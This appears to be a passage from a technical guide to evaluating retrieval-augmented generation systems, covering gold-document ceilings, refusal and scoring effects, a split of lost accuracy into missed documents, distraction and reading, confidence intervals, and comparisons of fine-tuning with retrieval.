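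One remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant text, then answer in a new prompt that contains only the copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no filler, it still raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2%, so shortening the input can't account for the whole gain. On a benchmark of long documents, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points. The method works only if the model copies the right text, but it's a useful check on a gold-document test. If wrong answers become correct, the model could use the evidence once the rest of the input was removed.

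Testers should report the number of input tokens beside every score. To compare the gold-document test with an open-corpus test, they should also run the gold-document test with enough distractors added to make its inputs as long as those in the open-corpus test.

### Prompt wording, refusals and reasoning

The effect of asking for citations differs greatly between models. Banerjee and colleagues gave models all the gold news articles plus 20 distractors, and asked for either an answer alone or an answer with the lines that supported it.

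| Reader | Questions | Answer alone | Answer with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88% | 88.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 75% | 54% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 75.5% | 48.2% |

These percentages measure only whether the answers were right. Asking for citations may make some models look at the evidence more carefully, while weaker models may struggle to answer and cite at the same time. A tester should therefore try a few prompts on a separate set of questions, choose the best one for each reader, and use it in all of that reader's tests.

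Letting models refuse also changes the score. In the test with eleven complete papers, the five proprietary models replied "unanswerable" to between 13% and 18% of the questions that the right paper could answer. A prompt that forbids refusals would recover some of those answers but also produce more confident errors when the evidence is missing. Even when allowed to refuse, GPT-5 refused only a third of the 12 questions that had no answer.

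Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions together can hide a difference between systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same overall with complete papers (0.60) as with three retrieved paragraphs (0.59). On answerable questions alone, it scored 0.59 with complete papers and 0.51 with the paragraphs. The model refused to answer more often when it had only the paragraphs, which lowered its score on answerable questions and raised it on unanswerable ones.

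Documents can also make a model refuse less often. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. The main run should allow refusals and count them separately from right and wrong answers. A second run on the refused questions, with a prompt that requires an answer, shows how many the model could have answered.

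Retrieved text that lacks the evidence can also keep a model from giving answers it would otherwise get right. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 12.0 to 14.4 on questions whose gold passage the retriever had missed, compared with 16.9 to 19.3 on the same questions with no documents. The paper attributes the drop to refusals, though misleading passages could have the same effect.

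The reader model should be allowed to reason before it answers if the finished system will allow this. Without reasoning, a question that requires linking several facts partly tests whether the model can link them in one step. The reasoning setting must be the same in all the tests being compared, or a gain from reasoning could be mistaken for a gain from better documents.

### Scoring rule

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison. Across all 50 questions about research papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a word-overlap F1 of 0.55 with retrieved paragraphs and 0.46 with complete papers. When GPT-5 judged the answers, Claude did as well or slightly better with complete papers. Banerjee and colleagues note that Claude tends to elaborate on yes-or-no answers, which lowers F1 but not the judge's score.

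Scores also depend on how strictly answers are graded. In the Bangladesh customs benchmark, which tests models on rules that change over time, Sobhani and colleagues gave full credit only when both the date and the meaning were right. On questions that required working out a date, GLM-4.6 scored 36.4% by this standard and 52.0% with partial credit.

A judge model is usually better for free-form answers, provided people check a sample of its verdicts. Sobhani and colleagues used a majority vote of three judge models and found that it agreed with two experts 94.2% of the time on average. Exact match is still useful as a second score because it's easy to reproduce.

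### Why readers fail with sufficient evidence

Reading loss includes both cases where the model fails to use good evidence and cases where the text doesn't contain enough evidence. Joren and colleagues used their sufficiency labels to separate the two, and counted right, wrong and refused answers in each group.

The larger models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) usually answered correctly when the text was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models from the Mistral and Gemma families often gave wrong answers or declined even with sufficient text.

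The leading models still got between 35% and 62% of questions right when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think most of these correct answers came from the models' memory. In other cases, the model picked the right one of two options by chance, or combined one fact from the text with another from memory.

The same split is useful in a gold-document test. Suppose the text is sufficient for 850 of 1,000 questions, and a reader correctly answers 680 of those and 40 of the other 150, for a total of 720. The reading loss of 28 points then divides into 17 points with sufficient text and 11 without. Better reading could recover the 17 points, but recovering the other 11 would mostly require better gold documents.

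Models sometimes fail with sufficient text because they have to combine facts. GPT-5.2's scores on the customs benchmark fell as the questions required more steps, even with the gold documents. It scored 86.6% when it had to find a value in one rule and 75.3% when it had to decide which of several rules applied on a given date. When it also had to calculate that date, it scored 59.7%. Each score comes from a different set of questions, so the number of steps may not be the only cause of the drop.

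Other failures occur when the text conflicts with what the model has learned. Banerjee and colleagues added to the input a sentence that the model needed for its answer. The sentence was either true or false, such as a claim that black coffee contains steamed milk, and the correct answer was always the one that followed from the text. With the false sentence, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models also lost more accuracy than GPT-5 did.

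This matters most for facts that have changed since training. Testers can find questions about these facts by looking for confident wrong answers in the closed-book test, and should report them separately.

### Nine models and eight tasks on customs rules

The customs benchmark, from August 2026, is a good test of whether a gold-document score is a ceiling, because it gives three scores for each model on each task. The questions are about 644 official documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Later documents often amend earlier ones, so the right answer depends on the date. The retrieval setting used a Google embedding model and supplied up to ten clauses per question. The next table gives each model's average accuracy over the eight tasks.

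| Model | Closed-book | Retrieval | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4 | 57.1 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 58.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 54.5 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.2 | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 26.4 | 52.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.0 | 47.7 | 60.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.5 | 45.4 | 50.4 |

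On these averages, the gold score looks like a ceiling for every model. The retrieval gap ranges from 4.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 12.4 for Gemma. However, Claude scores highest with retrieval and GPT-5.2 scores highest with the gold documents, so choosing a reader by its gold score would give a slightly weaker one for this retriever.

The pattern is different for individual tasks. The last column shows how many of the nine models scored higher with retrieval than with the gold documents.

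| Task | GPT-5.2: closed-book | GPT-5.2: retrieval | GPT-5.2: gold | Claude: retrieval | Claude: gold | Models better with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right rule or date from four options | 69.6 | 84.5 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 86.1 | 0 |
| Judge whether a statement is accurate | 58.6 | 83.7 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 9 |
| Put changes in date order | 25.7 | 31.4 | 66.2 | 26.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
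| Find a value in one rule | 41.8 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 94.1 | 88.0 | 6 |
| Find the value in force on a given date | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 0 |
| Calculate a date, then find the value | 11.1 | 32.4 | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.0 | 0 |
| Explain a policy change | 28.0 | 48.6 | 61.0 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Answer despite a false statement in the prompt | 1.8 | 21.5 | 26.7 | 22.1 | 14.7 | 2 |

Gold documents help most when the reader needs the complete history of a rule. Putting changes in date order requires every amendment, and ten retrieved clauses often leave some out. Retrieval does best on questions that a single clause can answer.

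The models judged statements better with retrieval than with the gold documents, and lucky yes-or-no guesses don't fully explain the difference. When a statement contained an error, the model also had to name the altered fact. The nine models averaged 57.8% on this with retrieval and 49.3% with the gold documents, and eight of the nine did better with retrieval.

Accuracy may be lower with the gold documents than with retrieval because the gold documents are long and contain irrelevant text, or because the other retrieved clauses contain useful evidence. The benchmark lists the clauses that support each answer, so a run with only those clauses could distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy rose above the retrieval score, the extra text in the gold documents would be the likely cause. If it stayed below, the other retrieved clauses were probably helping.

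In the last task, the models had difficulty overcoming a false statement in the prompt. None scored above 27.6%, even with the gold documents. In the retrieval setting, which placed the correct clauses above the false statement, the best score was 25.1%.

### When condensed text beats gold passages

Raw text can also be a poor use of a limited input. In *Thought-Retriever*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model condenses each question and its answer into a short note, called a thought. The system discards notes that are empty or too similar to existing ones. For a new question, it searches the remaining notes together with the original documents.

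The researchers compared this with an "oracle" that supplied the chunks whose words overlapped most with the reference answer. Both used the same reader, a Mixtral model, and at most 2,000 tokens of text. Three of the five tasks came from their own benchmark, AcademicEval. The scores are ROUGE-L F1.

| Task | Cases | Gold chunks | Thought-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the abstract of one paper | 100 | 0.278 | 0.290 |
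| Summarize five papers | 30 | 0.255 | 0.275 |
| Write a related-work section | 30 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Government reports | 100 | 0.255 | 0.232 |
| News events | 30 | 0.245 | 0.238 |

Feng and colleagues argue that the notes fit more information into the same space. That makes sense for the first two tasks, because 2,000 tokens of raw text cover only about a quarter of a single paper (about 8,300 tokens on average) and 6% of a set of five (about 33,600), while notes can also draw on the rest of the text.

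The gold chunks did better on the last two tasks, which Feng and colleagues describe as extraction. A condensed note may drop the exact details that such tasks require. The same risk applies to factual questions, because the answer is often a name or number that a summary could leave out.

The differences are small, and a lead of 0.002 over 30 cases means very little. The researchers used a language model to generate some of the earlier questions from each paper's title and abstract. If they did this for the abstract-writing task, the saved notes may have leaked information about the text that the reader had to produce. The gold chunks had a similar advantage, because the researchers used the reference to choose them.

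Shortening text isn't enough by itself. RECOMP, which compresses retrieved documents into summaries, scored 0.237 on single papers, while ordinary retrieval with the same retriever as Thought-Retriever scored 0.242. The gap was wider on sets of five papers, where RECOMP scored 0.202 and ordinary retrieval 0.232.

The oracle in this experiment was also not a gold document in the usual sense, because overlap with a reference abstract doesn't identify a complete set of evidence. The result shows that a system can beat a particular selection of raw text, but it leaves open whether notes can beat complete evidence for a factual question. To test that, a tester could have the reader summarize the gold document without seeing the reference answer, then answer from the summary alone.

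### Adding the gold document to the retrieved list

A second condition allows for useful evidence in other documents. The tester takes the retriever's top k results and leaves them unchanged if they include the gold document. Otherwise, the tester drops the lowest-ranked result and inserts the gold document at a random position, so that it isn't always last. A question with several gold documents may need several replacements.

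Suppose the top ten contain the gold document for 700 of 1,000 questions. The tester can reuse the open-corpus answers to those 700 and rerun the reader only on the other 300. Any change in the total score then comes from adding the missing evidence, because random variation can't change the reused answers. The same run later helps separate errors caused by missed documents from errors caused by distraction.

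The better of the gold-alone and gold-added scores is a practical ceiling for the system. Testers should choose the better condition once for each task, not question by question. If a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly in each condition, it will score about 50% in both, but at least one of its two answers will be right for about 75% of questions. Counting all of those questions as correct would raise the score by about 25 points through chance alone.

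Even a single choice of the higher of two scores tends to overstate accuracy, because the higher score may partly reflect luck, as with the Trento study's checkpoints. With 1,000 questions, two equally good conditions and accuracy near 70%, the overstatement is less than one percentage point on average. A small test, or one with many tasks, should use separate questions for choosing the condition and measuring its accuracy.

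The customs benchmark has no gold-added run, but taking the better of the retrieval and gold scores on each task shows how much the ceiling could rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average would go from 64.4% with the gold documents to 66.3%. Most of the increase comes from two tasks, finding a value in one rule and answering despite a false statement. The second has only 116 questions, so part of its gain may be chance.

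If the open-corpus score is still clearly higher than the practical ceiling, the tester should read the questions that the model answers correctly only with the original retrieved list. For these questions, the labels may have left out evidence, or the gold document may have displaced a useful one.

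## Assigning lost accuracy to missed documents, distraction and reading

Comparing the gold-document score with the open-corpus score gives the size of the retrieval gap but not its cause. To divide the gap by cause, a tester also needs to know, for each question, whether the retrieved text given to the reader included the gold document.

### The exact split

Call a question a hit if the retrieved text included the gold document and a miss if it didn't, and let h be the share of hits. The tester then works out accuracy separately for the two groups, in the gold-document test (g_hit and g_miss) and in the open-corpus test (a_hit and a_miss). The overall scores are weighted averages of these:

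g = h × g_hit + (1 − h) × g_miss

a = h × a_hit + (1 − h) × a_miss

Subtracting a from g gives the retrieval gap:

g − a = (1 − h)(g_miss − a_miss) + h(g_hit − a_hit)

The term multiplied by 1 − h is the accuracy lost to missed documents. The term multiplied by h is the accuracy lost to distraction, because on those questions the reader had the gold document in both tests but saw other text alongside it in only one. Reading loss, 1 − g, is the rest of the shortfall from a perfect score. The split needs no assumptions about the reader or the retriever, since it only regroups the same answers.

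Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Questions | Right with gold document | Right with open-corpus search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 700 | 644 (92%) | 602 (86%) | 42 |
| Misses | 300 | 240 (80%) | 60 (20%) | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 884 (88.4%) | 662 (66.2%) | 222 |

The retrieval gap is 22.2 points, of which 18.0 come from misses and 4.2 from distraction. Reading loss is another 11.6 points.

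The part of the gap labeled "distraction" also includes the effects of a longer input or a different position for the gold document, and it can be negative if the extra documents help. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which every input contained the gold document. One reader scored 80.8% when given several copies of it, and 73.9% when other retrieved documents replaced four of the copies. The number of documents didn't change, so the loss of 7 points came from their content, although having fewer copies of the gold document may also have mattered. This reader was also unusually easy to distract, as three others scored 6 to 7 points higher on the same retrieved documents.

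A retriever that always finds the gold document still returns distractors with it, so perfect recall would recover less than the full 18.0 points in the example. The gold-added run, which inserts the missing document into the retrieved list, measures the gain from better recall alone. Suppose the reader answers 72% of the 300 misses correctly in that run. Adding the missing documents then recovers 156 questions, or 15.6 points. The other 2.4 points count as distraction, raising that total to 6.6 points.

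### Why recall times gold accuracy goes wrong

Multiplying recall by gold-document accuracy to estimate the open-corpus score leaves out three effects. In the example, the product is 0.70 × 88.4%, or 61.9%, but the actual score is 66.2%. The retrieved questions are easier than average, so their accuracy with the gold document is 92% rather than 88.4%, which adds 2.5 points. The reader also correctly answers 20% of the questions whose gold document wasn't retrieved, which adds 6.0 points, while distraction subtracts 4.2. These effects partly cancel, and with other numbers they could cancel completely, so the product can match the measured score even when its assumptions are wrong.

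The shortcut also overstates the accuracy lost to missed documents. It counts every miss as a wrong answer, which gives a loss of 0.30 × 88.4%, or 26.5 points, more than the whole retrieval gap.

How often a model answers correctly when retrieval misses the answer depends heavily on the prompt and on how a miss is defined. Park and Lee counted a miss when none of the top five documents contained the answer string, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" in that case. On two question sets, their models answered between 0.09% and 11.5% of these questions correctly.

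GPT-5 did far better under a different definition. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 questions from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles and used the web pages cited there as gold documents. GPT-5 was right on 82.7% of questions when the top five results included every gold document and on 55.4% when they didn't.

Memory explains only part of that 55.4%. Excluding questions with a false premise, GPT-5 answered 53.7% of misses correctly even when it had failed the same question closed-book. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents contained the answer or enough clues to work it out. Their definition of a miss probably also contributed, because a Wikipedia sentence can cite several pages for one fact, and the absence of any one of them counts as a miss.

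Do and colleagues conclude that the retriever limits accuracy, but their figures suggest a more even split between retrieval and reading. The published scores imply that about 76% of the questions were hits. On that estimate, GPT-5 lost about 13 points to errors and refusals on hits and 11 on misses, so better search could recover at most 11 points. However, a fifth of the questions had a false premise, and GPT-5 handled only half of those correctly. Without them, the two losses would be roughly equal, or the loss on misses would be larger. The study doesn't include a gold-document run, which would show how many of the misses GPT-5 could have answered with the right pages.

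### Evidence that the reader never receives

The reader model may not receive the right passage even when the retriever finds it. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, followed 500 reading-comprehension questions through each stage of a pipeline. Cutting the text into 80-token chunks and discarding the shortest ones removed the answers to 23 questions before any search began, while using 140-token chunks removed the answers to 3.

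The reader was Flan-T5-base, a small and now old model, and the pipeline gave it about 452 tokens of retrieved text. The table shows averages over several chunk sizes.

| Chunks retrieved | Right paragraph found | Answer in the reader's input | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

With more chunks, the retrieved text contained the answer more often, but accuracy fell beyond three chunks. Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the model or that the program cut off part of the prompt. Truncation seems a likely cause because inputs averaged 470 tokens with five chunks, close to the 512-token limit. The question came after the documents, so cutting the end of a long prompt could have removed it.

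Under the split, such a loss would count as distraction, and a tester might then waste time looking for a better reranker. To avoid this, the tester should save the exact text that reaches the reader, count a question as a hit only if that text contains the evidence, and check that the text also contains the question.

### Finding some of the evidence or all of it

For questions that need several facts, the result depends heavily on what counts as a hit. The news questions that Banerjee and colleagues used come from the MultiHop-RAG benchmark and have two to four gold facts each. The table gives recall on all 2,255 questions for different numbers of chunks retrieved from the collection of 6,296.

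| Chunks retrieved | At least one gold fact found | All gold facts found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

Simple probability produces much the same gap between finding all the facts a question needs and finding at least one. Banerjee and colleagues may also be right that similarity search can't anticipate which combination of passages a question will need. If a retriever finds each of m facts independently with probability r, it finds all of them with probability r^m and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m. In a sample of 50 of these questions, the top ten chunks contained about half of the individual facts. With r = 0.5, the retriever would find both of two facts 25% of the time and at least one 75% of the time. For three facts, the figures are 12.5% and 87.5%. The measured figures, 19% for all and 82% for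 at least one, lie between these. To find all three facts for 80% of questions, a retriever would have to find each one about 93% of the time.

When questions need several documents, it makes sense to sort them into groups by whether the reader received all, some or none of the evidence. As before, each group's share of the questions multiplied by its drop in accuracy gives its part of the retrieval gap.

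### What the MultiHop-RAG comparison measures

Banerjee and colleagues call their method of requiring cited lines evidence-based generation. Their October 2026 study compares answers from the ten top-ranked chunks with answers from all the gold articles plus 20 random ones, about 58,000 tokens in total. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for six readers, whether or not the citations were right:

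| Reader | Questions | Ten retrieved chunks | Gold articles guaranteed | Gap | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 60 | 86 | 26 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 48 | 82 | 34 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 44 | 78 | 34 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 52.5 | 88.5 | 36 | 11.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 41.5 | 54 | 12.5 | 46 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 28.5 | 48.2 | 19.7 | 51.8 |

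The study's title places the bottleneck in retrieval rather than reading. That fits the first four readers but not the last two, which lost far more accuracy even with the gold articles. The diagnosis can also change with the prompt. When GPT-OSS-120B didn't have to cite lines, its gap was 27.5 points and its remaining loss was 25 points.

GPT-5's 26-point gap reflects more than missed evidence, because the two inputs came from different pools of articles. In one condition, the retriever had to find the right articles among 609 and then the right chunks within them. In the other, GPT-5 received whole articles, with their context intact, and the distractors were random articles rather than close matches. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest another run that searches only the gold articles and the same 20 distractors.

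The 50-question pilot also shows that the recall shortcut can be badly wrong. Ten chunks contained all the gold facts for 28% of the pilot questions, compared with 19% for the full set. The shortcut therefore predicts a score of 24% (28% × 86%), but GPT-5 scored 60%. Even if it got all 14 fully covered questions right, it must also have got at least 16 of the other 36 right. Most pilot questions asked the model to compare reports or put events in order. Such questions often have few possible answers, so guessing probably helped.

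For 90% of the pilot questions, 200 chunks contained all the gold facts, so misses could account for at most 10 points of any gap between a model's scores with the chunks and with the gold articles. GPT-5 scored 76% with the chunks, exactly 10 points below its score with the gold articles, so misses could explain its whole gap. Nemotron's gap was larger. When asked for an answer alone, it scored 51% with 200 chunks and 75.5% with the gold articles. If coverage on its 200 questions was similar, at least 14 of those 24.5 points came from something other than misses. The inputs were about the same length, so the likely causes are harder distractors and the loss of context when articles are split into chunks.

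### Checking the citations

Full credit requires a correct answer and a citation of every labelled line. With the gold articles guaranteed, GPT-5 earned full credit on 28% of the pilot questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 8%, far below their scores for the answers alone.

The rule gives too much credit when retrieval fails. With four chunks, all the gold facts were present for only 14% of questions, yet GPT-5 earned full credit on 34%, because a fact the retriever missed has no line number in the input and the model isn't required to cite it. GPT-5's full-credit score fell to 22% with 200 chunks. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such declines to models losing track of which chunk they used, but the scoring rule probably explains much of the drop, since each extra fact retrieved is another line to cite. Counting a missing fact as an uncited one would fix this. The rule also has no penalty for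 unnecessary citations, so a model could pass by citing every line.

A model may also leave a sentence uncited because it already knew the information. In a separate test, one sentence gave a fact about a character, such as lactose intolerance, and another gave general knowledge, such as that a cappuccino contains milk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 64.6% of the time and the general one 21.4%, perhaps because it already knew the general fact. One way to test whether an answer depends on the cited lines is to delete them and ask again. If the answer doesn't change, the model had another source for it.

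### How refusals can hide the gap

Banerjee and colleagues' comparison of eleven complete research papers with three retrieved paragraphs, called QASPER-MP, does use matched pools. Refusals hid a difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores there, and they reverse the ranking in GPT-5's. These are GPT-5's results, with the paragraphs grouped by paper:

| | Complete papers | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
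| Score on all 50 questions | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Score on 38 answerable questions | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Score on 12 unanswerable questions | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Answerable questions refused | 16% | 32% |

GPT-5 does better overall with the paragraphs, but on answerable questions it does better with the complete papers. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions, and at these rates the paragraphs give better results when more than about 9% of the questions are unanswerable. This threshold is rough because the figures for unanswerable questions come from only 12 cases.

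A larger test with open-weight models showed the same pattern of refusals. On 150 answerable questions, GLM-5.2 scored 0.74 and refused 7% of the questions when given complete papers, but scored 0.48 and refused 33% when given the paragraphs. On 50 unanswerable questions, scores were better with the paragraphs.

Refusals are a poor substitute for labels showing whether the retrieved documents contain the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters, each instructed to refuse if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of questions with insufficient documents, and they refused up to 29.7% of questions with sufficient documents.

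### Splitting long answers into claims

A long answer can be partly right, but the split above can't show this if each answer is scored as either right or wrong. *RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scores individual claims instead. A language model breaks both the answer and the reference into short factual claims, then checks which claims each text supports. A chunk is relevant if it supports at least one reference claim, and an answer claim counts as wrong if the reference doesn't support it.

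The researchers tested eight systems on 4,162 questions in ten subject areas. The table gives average percentages for GPT-4 as the reader, with BM25 and with the dense retriever E5-Mistral.

| Measure | What it counts | BM25 | E5-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | Reference claims that the retrieved chunks support | 74.0 | 83.5 |
| Context precision | Retrieved chunks that are relevant | 52.3 | 61.8 |
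| Context utilization | Retrieved reference claims that the answer includes | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Faithfulness | Answer claims that the chunks support | 87.9 | 92.9 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Answer claims that are wrong but supported by a relevant chunk | 26.2 | 28.9 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Answer claims that are wrong but supported by an irrelevant chunk | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Answer claims that are wrong and in no chunk | 8.7 | 5.7 |
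| Self-knowledge | Answer claims that are right but in no chunk | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Overall recall | Reference claims that the answer includes | 49.7 | 53.0 |

Claim recall multiplied by context utilization gives the share of reference claims that the retriever found and the answer used. For E5-Mistral that is 0.835 × 60.4%, or about 50%, and GPT-4 supplied the other 3 points of recall without support from the chunks. Context utilization barely changed between the two retrievers. If it stayed near 60% with perfect retrieval, recall would rise only to about 60%, so most of the missing claims were in the retrieved chunks but left out of GPT-4's answers. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because GPT-4 had expanded many of the references from short answers into long ones, and a good answer doesn't need every detail.

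The noise measures may also overstate errors, because they count a true statement as wrong if the reference omits it. With E5-Mistral as the retriever, 38% of GPT-4's claims counted as wrong, and about three quarters of those had support in a relevant chunk. Ru and colleagues interpret this as the reader trusting everything in a useful chunk. Since answers averaged 12 claims, however, some of those counted as wrong may be true statements missing from the reference. Checking a sample would show how many were false.

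Ru and colleagues also had people compare 280 pairs of answers. The overall scores correlated with people's overall preferences at 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators and 0.48 for the best competing method. This supports the overall scores but doesn't test whether the individual measures identify the right cause. RAGChecker needs only one run per question, so it can measure how the reader used the chunks it got, but not what the same reader would have done with the gold document.

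Reading some of the failures is still the best way to decide what to repair. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error, from badly cut chunks to arithmetic mistakes. In one example, the question is why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer refers to it only as "the country", because the name was in the previous chunk, so the retriever ranked the passage too low. This counts as a missed document in the split, but the remedy is to change how the system cuts its documents. The types overlap and one error can cause another, so their counts, unlike the parts of the split, don't add up to the lost accuracy.

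### How precise the split is

Because both tests use the same questions, the tester should compare the answers question by question. Let b be the share of questions that only the gold-document test gets right, and c the share that only the open-corpus test gets right. The retrieval gap is b − c, and for n independent questions its standard error is:

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

Suppose b is 25% and c is 3%, close to the values in the invented example. The gap is 22 points, and its 95% interval extends about 3 points either way with 1,000 questions and about 13 points with 50.

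McNemar's test is used to check whether a difference is real. It uses only the questions a model got right in one condition and wrong in the other, and tests whether they split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. The published totals for GPT-5 on MultiHop-RAG don't give that split, but they limit it. GPT-5 got 43 of 50 questions right with the gold articles and 30 with ten chunks. At one extreme, it gained 13 questions with the gold articles and lost none. At the other, it gained 20 and lost 7, since it got only 7 wrong with the gold articles. Even in that least favourable case, a split so uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The direction of the difference is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain, because the 95% interval extends 12 to 19 points either side of 26, depending on the split.

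Measuring a small component of the gap takes more questions than measuring the gap itself. In the invented example, suppose the 42 questions lost to distraction are the net result of 56 losses and 14 gains. The estimate of 4.2 points then has a margin of error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 questions and about 7 points with 50. A 50-question pilot could therefore detect the retrieval gap easily but be unable to show that distraction exists.

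A paired bootstrap gives an interval for every part of the split. The tester draws 1,000 questions at random, with replacement, from the original 1,000, keeping each question's hit-or-miss label and both of its answers. The tester then recalculates the whole split, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results for each part as its interval. Banerjee and colleagues report bootstrap margins of about 6 to 7 points for single scores on 200 questions. Checking whether two such intervals overlap can miss real differences between conditions, because it ignores the fact that both conditions used the same questions.

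Questions about the same subject aren't independent. The Trento study wrote ten questions about each of 100 people and places, and if the retriever misses a subject's page for one question, it may miss it for most of the ten. Drawing single questions would then make the intervals too narrow. The tester should instead draw subjects, each with all its questions.

With m questions per entity and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten questions per entity and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, which widens a 3-point margin of error to about 5 points. A thousand questions about 100 entities would then be only as informative as about 360 independent ones.

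## Why training on new documents usually recovers less than retrieval

In most published comparisons, including the Trento study, training a model on new documents recovers only part of the gain from retrieval, and sometimes makes the model worse.

### Training on plain text

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, made one of the first direct comparisons of training and retrieval. They used three 7-billion-parameter models: Mistral, Llama 2 and Orca 2 (a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions). They trained each on Wikipedia articles for up to five epochs, using continued pretraining, which the paper calls unsupervised fine-tuning. For retrieval, a dense retriever searched the same articles and passed up to five chunks to the original model.

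Some of the questions came from five subjects in MMLU, such as anatomy and prehistory, that the models' original training had probably covered. Averaged over all models, subjects and prompts, accuracy was 54.0% before further training, 55.4% after it and 60.1% with retrieval. Retrieval did better in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The reported scores probably overstate its lead a little, because they match the best of five settings for the number of chunks. On anatomy, Mistral's score ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on that number. Even the lowest of these scores was higher than the 57.0% Mistral reached after further training.

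The other test used facts from after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023. Ovadia and colleagues also tried training on ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each chunk of text.

| Model | Closed-book, before training | After plain training | After training with paraphrases | Retrieval, before training | Retrieval, after plain training |
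|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 | 81.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 | 32.6 |

Plain training recovered 6% of retrieval's benefit for Mistral and 13% for Orca 2. Adding paraphrases raised these shares to 27% and 26%. Every question came from a chunk in the index, which favoured retrieval, so these retrieval scores are closer to a gold-document ceiling than scores from a search of the open web would be.

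After training, Llama 2 scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy with the same retriever and documents also fell, from 58.5% to 32.6% (last column), so training must have damaged its ability to use a document or to choose an answer, as well as its recall of facts.

### Training on questions about obscure subjects

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, trained twelve models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters on question-answer pairs rather than ordinary prose. They used a memory-saving form of LoRA and pairs that a language model had written from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. They tested the models on simple facts, such as a person's city of birth, often about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few views.

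The next table shows accuracy on PopQA, one of the three question sets. In the "Dense retrieval" column, the reader received the top-ranked document. In the last column, it received the summary from the right article. The last column is effectively a gold-document test, although the answer is sometimes elsewhere in the article.

| Model | Closed-book, before training | Closed-book, after training | Dense retrieval | Right summary supplied |
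|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 1.6B | 17.0 | 21.8 | 55.7 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5 | 30.7 | 60.1 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 32.8 | 61.5 | 81.3 |

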